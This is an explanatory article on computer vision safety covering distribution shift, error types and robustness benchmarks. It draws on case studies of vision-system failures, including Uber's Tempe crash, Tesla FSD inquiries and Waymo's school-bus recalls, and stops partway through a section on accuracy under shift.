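# Safety of computer vision models: how they fail and what is done about it

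## What does a vision model do, and when is its error a safety failure?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. A vision model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an image and returns a label, the positions of objects, a map of the pixels or a piece of text. Cars brake in response to the output of these models, radiologists read scans the models have marked, and warehouse robots use them to find and pick up parcels. The models make mistakes in all of these settings. Most hurt nobody, and safety research deals with the mistakes that can hurt people.

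### From pixels to probabilities

A model that sorts street photographs into three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and traffic sign) receives each photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, for a total of 150,528 numbers, usually between 0 and 255. In a photograph of a person standing at a kerb, the person's dark coat is a block of low values, and nothing in the grid marks it as a coat.

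The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger patterns such as wheels or legs. The result is a shorter list of numbers, the image's features. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write the whole model as a feature extractor followed by a prediction head. The head combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

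$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are 3.0 for pedestrian, 1.0 for cyclist and 0.0 for traffic sign. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

The three probabilities always sum to one. If the model is shown a picture of a horse, it still divides all the probability between pedestrian, cyclist and traffic sign, because it has no fourth output. A probability of 0.844 also doesn't guarantee that 84% of such answers are correct. The agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy is called calibration, and models often lack it.

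The weights come from training. A program runs the model on a large set of labelled images and computes a loss for each, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the label is pedestrian and 2.17 if it is cyclist. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian is. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) counts this as one way machine learning differs from ordinary safety engineering, because there is no formal design specification to check the finished model against, only the training data.

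A classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector outputs a box around each object it finds, with a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so it can trace the edge of a road or a tumour. An image-caption encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, maps images and sentences into one shared space of features. A user can then classify a picture by finding the written description closest to it. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text.

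### How the images in use can differ from the training images

The training distribution, P(x, y), is the population of images and labels from which the training data came. It gives the probability of drawing image *x* together with label *y*. It also determines P(x), how often each kind of image occurs; P(y), how common each class is; and P(y given x), how likely a label is to be correct for a particular image. A distribution shift is any difference between this population and the images the model receives in use.

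In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y given x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model that developers train on daytime images and then use at night. A pedestrian should get the same label at night, but the pixel values are quite different. Covariate shift also occurs when a camera starts to produce blurred images, a sensor mounting works loose and vibrates, there is more fog than the designers planned for, or somebody imports a car built for American roads into Britain.

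In label shift, P(y) changes while the look of each class, P(x given y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained in August on chest X-rays from a population in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Infected lungs look the same as they did in August, but there are more of them, and this changes how any ambiguous image should be read. Suppose a faint shadow is 200 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that shadow has a 17% chance of pneumonia when the base rate is 0.1% and a 91% chance when it is 5%. The model's weights still encode the August rate. The shift does not change P(y given x) for images that make the label certain, as the textbook *Dive into Deep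 Learning* (2021) points out.

Lipton and colleagues show that a clinic could estimate the new pneumonia rate without new diagnoses. Suppose the August tests showed that the model catches 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients. The share of patients it flags in January must equal 0.6 times the true rate plus 0.0004 times the remainder. If that share is 5%, the true rate is about 8.3%. The calculation fails if the scanner has also changed, since X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia would then look different. It also requires that every class encountered in use appeared in training.

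Semantic shift breaks that last condition. Objects appear that belong to none of the trained classes, so P(y) is now above zero for a label that had zero probability in training, and every answer the model can give is wrong. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle, where bicycles are a category unknown to the system. The unfamiliar object may also closely resemble a familiar one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs.

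A model should respond differently to covariate shift and semantic shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model still gets the label right, whereas under semantic shift the model should make no prediction and hand the case over. A single image can involve both shifts, such as one of an unfamiliar vehicle at night.

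Papers define label shift and semantic shift inconsistently, which causes confusion. Yang and colleagues write "semantic (label) shift", as if the two were the same. Hodge and colleagues treat label shift as a type of semantic shift and illustrate it with a new class. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as any change in P(y given x), which would include label shift in the pneumonia example. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes covariate, label and semantic shift. This is more useful for safety because a clinic can correct for a changed disease rate by arithmetic, but not for a disease the model has no output for.

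### What a test score measures

Developers test a model on labelled images that they held back from training. The quantity they are after is the generalisation error, the probability that the model *h* gives a wrong label to an image drawn at random from the distribution *D*:

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,]$$

Nobody can compute a model's error rate over *D* directly, because nobody has the whole of *D*. The error rate on the test set is an estimate of it, and Mohseni and colleagues explain that this estimate assumes the test images are independent draws from *D*. With 500 errors on 10,000 such images, the error rate is 5% and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. This estimate is precise for images like those in the test set. But test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, with the same cameras, cities and months, so the interval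 does not cover the error rate on images from other cameras, cities or months.

An average error rate can also hide a high error rate on a small part of the test set. Suppose 2% of the test photographs show night scenes, and the model errs on 40% of those and 4.3% of the daytime ones. Its overall error rate is about 5%. If the same model is used in a delivery van that does half its driving after dark, the error rate rises to about 22%. Reporting the error rate for night scenes separately would have revealed the problem.

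Another limit of accuracy is that every mistake lowers it by the same amount, whether the model confuses two dog breeds or fails to detect a child in the road. Choosing different test images does not fix this.

### From error to harm

Object detectors show the difference best, because they can be wrong in several ways. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for analysing detectors, sort the mistakes by how far each predicted box overlaps a real object. They measure this by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no contact. Four of their error types matter most here:

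- **Missed object:** no predicted box accounts for a real object.
- **Phantom object:** a box overlaps every real object by 0.1 or less.
- **Wrong place:** the class is right but the overlap lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
- **Wrong class:** the overlap is at least 0.5 but the class is wrong.

The toolbox has two more error types, one for duplicate boxes and one for boxes with both the wrong class and the wrong location. The thresholds are conventions. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size. If the predicted box is 10 pixels off to one side, the IoU is 0.6 and the box counts as correct. At 15 pixels, the IoU is 0.45 and it counts as an error. Whether either offset is dangerous depends on how far away the person is and what the car does next.

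The usual summary score, mean average precision (mAP), reduces all of these errors to one number by combining the share of predicted boxes that are right with the share of real objects found, across all confidence levels and classes. Bolya and colleagues separate the causes by correcting one type of error at a time and recording how much the score rises. They also warn that tuning a detector for mAP alone can neglect the errors that matter for a given use. In tumour detection, a doctor can redraw an inaccurate box, but a robot's grip may fail if the box is slightly off. The table compares more uses.

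| Error | Car that brakes by itself | Radiologist reviewing marked scans | Robot arm picking parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No braking for a pedestrian | Radiologist may still find the tumour, unless she relies on the marks | Part stays in the bin |
| Phantom object | Sudden braking, with a risk of a rear collision | A second look, at worst a needless biopsy | Gripper closes on air |
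| Wrong place | Pedestrian appears to be outside the car's path | Little, since she can redraw the outline | Gripper drops or strikes the part |
| Wrong class | Little if the car brakes for both classes; serious if it takes a person for a post | Cancer passed as benign, or the reverse | Wrong part enters the assembly |

Current work uses the same error types. Adeniji et al. (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, apply them to blood-smear images, where detecting a parasite that isn't there could lead to treatment for a disease the patient does not have. The types also suit vision-language models. Because mAP requires a confidence score for every box, *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) uses the toolbox's error types instead.

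Even for a car, missing a pedestrian in one video frame rarely causes an accident. Hodge and colleagues divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and the vision model is part of the second step. At 30 frames a second, one missed frame lasts 33 milliseconds, and the model may detect the pedestrian in the next. If the misses continue for two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. Misses in successive frames are not independent, because the dark coat or odd posture that caused the first miss is still there in the tenth frame. If a detector misses a person in one frame in ten, multiplying the probabilities gives a one in ten billion chance of ten misses in a row, which understates the risk because it assumes independence.

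Mohseni and colleagues treat dependability, meaning few prediction errors, as a property of the model, and safety as a property of the whole system. An error becomes a safety failure when a person or machine acts on it and no later step prevents the harm. The risk therefore depends largely on who or what receives the output. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that systems which only make recommendations to people typically have limited potential for harm, while systems in direct control can do damage that nobody is able to correct. But human review helps only with the cases that reach a reviewer, and the same paper notes that a classifier can give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for inspection.

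### Why AI safety research took up vision models

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was an early and influential attempt to study AI accidents through experiments. It defined an accident as harmful and unexpected behaviour from a system built for some other purpose. It listed five research problems: harmful side effects, gaming of the reward signal, oversight that takes too much effort to apply often, dangerous exploration during learning, and distributional shift.

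Amodei and colleagues set two requirements for a model in unfamiliar conditions: it should often perform well, and it should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. They observed that most machine learning systems are only required to work when the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is "difficult to check and rare in practice". They also worried that learned safety checks, such as a visual system that judges whether a route is clear, might fail silently. The usual mathematical solution is to assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but their relationship to the labels does not, and to reweight the training examples to resemble the new conditions. Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test this assumption without labels from the new conditions, which are scarce.

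Their main example was speech recognition, but images suited the programme very well because large labelled collections already existed. A researcher can blur a photograph, darken it or add artificial fog with a few lines of code, and the correct label stays known, so counting the new errors takes almost no work. Liu and colleagues describe another easy test, in which a model trained on photographs of chairs and bicycles has to recognise them in paintings, as people easily can. Images also made it simple to study adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody alters on purpose to make a model err. Engineering guidelines class these as security hazards, separate from natural hazards such as fog, but Mohseni and colleagues note that machine learning papers often use "safety" for both.

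## How have vision systems failed in use?

The best evidence of how a perception error leads to harm comes from investigators, who can compare a system's logs with video of what happened. In the United States, two federal bodies do this for road vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) establishes the probable cause of an accident and issues recommendations, but cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can press manufacturers to recall defective ones. Outside transport, such records are rarer, and accounts of failures come from researchers, officials and companies.

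### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), so she was then roughly 110 metres ahead. An ordinary car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, can stop from that speed in about 28 metres.

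The system did not brake, because it kept changing its classification of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
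| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber's software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right, but after each change the system treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

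The system finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but then did nothing for one second, a delay Uber had built in because false alarms were making its cars brake and swerve needlessly. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. That left only the operator in the driver's seat, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

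The car had cameras and radar, but most of the changing classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so the crash is not evidence about image models alone. A camera-only system could have the same design flaw, because any tracker that discards an object's history when its label changes will lose track of a person whose label keeps changing.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

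Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. Tesla dropped radar from its mass-market cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which a car using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

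NHTSA asked whether FSD could detect when its cameras' view had become poor, as it does in fog, and respond properly, for instance by warning the driver early enough. Amodei and colleagues had called for the same ability in 2016.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it can prepare to seek a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the loss of visibility or alerted the driver only just before the collision. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An engineering analysis is not a finding that the cars are defective. But the pattern is worrying because FSD relies on a human supervisor, and a driver who gets no warning has little reason to take over.

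### A false gun alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, software that searches security camera footage for guns raised an alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. It had flagged a 16-year-old student outside the building who had an empty crisp packet, not a gun.

The district's security staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert. The principal did not notice the cancellation and reported the alarm to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student, searched him and found no weapon. Omnilert, which sells the software, said the process had worked as intended because the software had passed a possible threat to people to check.

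That defence is partly fair. Visible guns are so rare in schools that even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. If a district's cameras film 100,000 hand-held objects a day and the software wrongly flags one in a million, it will raise a false alarm every ten days on average. If somebody shows a real gun once in five years, staff will see about 180 false alarms for each true one. A system like this depends on the people who check the alerts. In Baltimore County they correctly cancelled the alert, but the cancellation didn't stop the call to the police. Similar failures of checking have led to wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches.

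### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Vision systems can also fail without mislabeling an image. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it is not treated in time. Google developed a model that detects it in photographs of the back of the eye, and in tests the model was about as accurate as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) draws on observations of the model in use at 11 Thai clinics and interviews with the nurses who ran the screening.

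Before the system arrived, nurses sent their photographs to an ophthalmologist and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The model could give a result while the patient was still in the clinic. As a safeguard, Google designed the system to reject any photograph below a set quality. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, so the photographs came out dim or blurred. Nurses could see that parts of some rejected images were readable.

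Under the study protocol, patients whose images the model rejected had to see an eye specialist elsewhere, which for some meant a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed grading, because each photograph had to reach a remote server first.

The refusals were cautious and probably prevented some wrong diagnoses, but they left patients to bear the consequences of the uncertainty. A refusal is only safe if somebody can deal with the refused case, for example by retaking the photograph or having a specialist read it remotely. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the model at nine Thai screening sites and reported 94.7% accuracy, so the difficulties in the first study are little evidence of how well the model read good photographs.

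### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses stop in the road to let children on and off. The driver switches on flashing red lights and folds out a stop sign, called a stop arm, from the side of the bus. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop, but the rules for wider roads vary. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

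On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passed close to children who were getting off, and drove away down the other side past the extended stop arm. TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that the car could not see the lights or the stop arm from where it was. But the car's side of the bus had another signal, a long bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking too close.

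NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It had only this one media report, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that there had very likely been similar incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 there since the start of the school year in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply, had a software fix and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

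#### What the recall was for

Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles and attributes the fault to a software change that had little to do with recognising buses. Waymo had programmed the cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus with its signals on could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

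Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before the recall began. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over waiting for a bus.

The dates suggest that this was not the only cause. Waymo deployed the August release widely in mid-September and dated the first known event to 22 September. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded bus violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. The recall report attributes 12 citations to the behaviour. Austin alone had more incidents than that, although police may not issue a citation for every incident.

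The violations continued after the fix. Austin's count had reached 20 by 5 December (CBS News, *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus*) and 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). On 19 December a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus. That month, Waymo met the Austin district to review data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Waymo would have had little reason to collect this data if its cars already recognised the signals reliably, so it was probably working on perception too.

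#### The question on 12 January

The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary account of one incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is unusually clear about what the software and a person each did.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an Austin school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a road with two lanes in each direction and no median, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

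The car's software sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited for a reply, a fourth vehicle went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The car's initial response was correct. The software was uncertain about the bus, so it waited and asked a human agent, as safety researchers generally recommend. The agent gave the wrong answer, and the software acted on it. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not explained why the agent said no and was still determining the probable cause. What the agent could see on the screen and how long the interface allowed for an answer would matter a great deal.

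The November fix dealt with cars that drove on because they wrongly concluded they were obstructing the bus. It would not obviously help a car that drives on because a remote agent has told it there are no active signals. NHTSA had seen that this could happen. Forty days before the incident, it had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how the system detects and classifies such buses.

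#### How dangerous was it?

Waymo points out that none of these incidents caused a collision. It adds in its recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. This is a reasonable point, but the law requires drivers to stop because a child can step out from behind a bus with very little warning.

In a separate accident on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a girl who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school. She had minor injuries and, according to the NTSB, did not need an ambulance. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo says its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that account is right,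 the car had too little time to stop even though its perception worked almost perfectly. NHTSA is examining whether the car should have been driving differently near a school at that hour, which can't be judged from detection accuracy.

Waymo has since recalled cars for a problem that may have had more to do with recognition. According to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway work zones at least 13 times in spring 2026, seven of them in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. The stated cause was that the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failed to recognize the construction zone", so it is unclear how many of the 13 were failures of perception. This time Waymo restricted the cars' freeway driving while it looked for the cause. According to its recall report to NHTSA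 (2026), Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

#### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation of the school-bus incidents and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). It also said it would answer the agency's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time (Ecoloauto, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

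The query does not establish that the fix failed, because the period after the fix is much longer than the roughly two months between the faulty software's wide release and its repair. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the real rates, because the agency's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post that links to the filing.

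Waymo's reply also has gaps. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and the police must then decide to issue it, so an absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of violations would be. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are on the road. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reported the last incident to reach the news, on 25 March, which is consistent with Waymo's statement.

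### Common features, and the missing failure rate

In several of these cases, the system had useful information before things went wrong. Uber's car had detected Herzberg in time to stop, the Waymo car in Austin was already stationary, and the security staff in Baltimore County had cancelled the alarm. That information was lost in a later step, through a rule for predicting movement, a remote agent's answer or a message that the principal missed. In the Tesla crashes, by contrast, the cameras lost their view and the software apparently did not register this in time. People were part of the safeguards in every case, but they often had too little warning or information to do the job well.

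We can't use these cases to estimate how often vision systems fail. Investigators examined them because somebody had died or a video had reached the news, and they don't examine ordinary journeys. The number of known failures also depends on whether anyone records them. Austin's district could count its violations because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Los Angeles Unified, another large district in Waymo's territory, told Blad that it had no documented incidents, which could mean safer driving or poorer records.

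Calculating a failure rate requires counting opportunities for failure as well as failures. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, but that figure is too vague to calculate a rate from, and it comes from the company itself. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure outsiders would need. Drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, based on a survey, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street did not belong to Waymo. But human drivers cover vastly more miles than robotaxis, so the raw totals do not show who is safer. Published crash rates for robotaxi fleets do adjust for distance, but they leave out cases where a car illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone.

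## Why does accuracy fall when images differ from the training images?

Covariate shift changes an image's pixels but not its correct label. The model's weights stay fixed, so the new pixels produce different features, and the model may predict a different class.

Suppose a pedestrian detector relies on a single feature, the contrast between an upright shape and its background. In daylight, pedestrians score about 5 on this feature and signposts about 3, so training sets the threshold at 4. At dusk, all contrast falls by 30%. Pedestrians now score 3.5 and signposts 2.1, and the detector misses every pedestrian. The feature still separates people from posts, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Thick fog is worse because it can remove the difference between their scores. Real networks combine thousands of features over many layers, and a small change in early features can grow as it passes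 through later layers.

Accuracy can also fall because difficult images become more common, as with the delivery van at night. Reweighting the training examples can help in that case, but it can't help with a kind of image that the training set lacks.

### ImageNet-C: damaged photographs

Most early measurements used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 more for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged the test photographs in 15 ways to make ImageNet-C:

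- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption has five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Many of the corruptions imitate physical effects, such as the noise a camera produces in low light. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how accurate models are on corruptions they were not trained on.

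They score a model *f* on corruption *c* by adding up its error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. The mean over all 15 types, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a standard later network, scored 76.7. It did best on brightness, at 57, and worst on frosted-glass blur, at 89.

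Much of that improvement came from ResNet-50 being better at clean images. A second measure, the relative corruption error, therefore subtracts each model's clean error first. Suppose a corruption gives AlexNet an average error of 80% and ResNet-50 one of 61%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 61/80, or 76%. But AlexNet already gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and ResNet-50 23.9%, so the corruption added 36.5 points to AlexNet's error and 37.1 to ResNet-50's. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 37.1/36.5, or 102%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in their real data. Newer networks made fewer errors overall, but corruption reduced their accuracy by about as much as it had for older ones.

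### ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet: new photographs

Models in use mostly process ordinary new photographs, not artificially damaged ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. On the 10,000 new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, of which sampling error could explain only about one. The best model's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%.

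Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, the original accuracies almost returned. They found little sign of another suspected cause, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over nearly a decade of reuse. If that were the cause, the newest models should have gained least on new images. Instead, the ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

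Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of ImageNetV2's extra difficulty to how Recht and colleagues selected its images. Recht and colleagues had matched the new photographs to the old by the share of workers who agreed with each label. With few workers per image, this share is a noisy estimate, and selecting on it lets in images that are more ambiguous than their measured agreement suggests. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that models fail on equally clear new photographs, and better evidence that test scores depend heavily on how people choose the test images.

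*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately made a much larger change to the images. Photographs on the web tend to show objects in typical positions and places, such as an upright chair in a dining room. For ObjectNet, 5,982 paid participants photographed objects in their own homes. An app told each person which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object, and which of three angles to photograph it from. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared classes, leading models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

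Part of this drop came from clutter. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around each target object and ran the models on the boxes alone. One older model recognised 27% of bananas in whole photographs and 70% in the boxes. Cropping recovered about 10 to 15 points of the loss compared with the published results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of pre-training on very large image collections, also found that cropping gave a solid improvement. Borji noticed some wrong labels and some objects that people could barely recognise, but he estimated that even under generous assumptions a gap of at least 15 points would remain.

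Object detectors also lost accuracy. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the detector EfficientDet had an average precision of 51.2 on COCO, the usual detection benchmark, and 23.9 on ObjectNet images labeled with bounding boxes. Its average precision on large objects alone fell from 64.8 to 24.7, so small objects were not the main reason for the drop.

### WILDS: other hospitals, cameras and years

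The shifts that matter for safety usually come from using a model at a new site or for longer than planned. *WILDS* (2020) assembled ten datasets with such shifts. The table shows how *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) and *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) divide four of the image datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Trained on | Tested on |
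|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal, from 182 options | 243 camera traps | 48 other camera traps |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour tissue | 3 hospitals | 1 other hospital |
| FMoW | Name the land use, from 62 options | Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Satellite images from 2016–2018 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | 14 countries | 5 other countries |

FMoW is usually scored by accuracy in the region of the world where the model performs worst. On Camelyon17, models trained the standard way were about 93% accurate on new images from the training hospitals, but about 70% accurate on images from the new hospital. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which changes the colours without changing the diagnosis. WILDS also tested methods designed to handle distribution shift, but a performance gap remained on every dataset.

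### Accuracy on the line

The steady ranking of models on ImageNetV2 turned out to be part of a wider pattern. If each model is a point on a graph, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and accuracy under shift on the other, the points often lie close to a straight line. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 was:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

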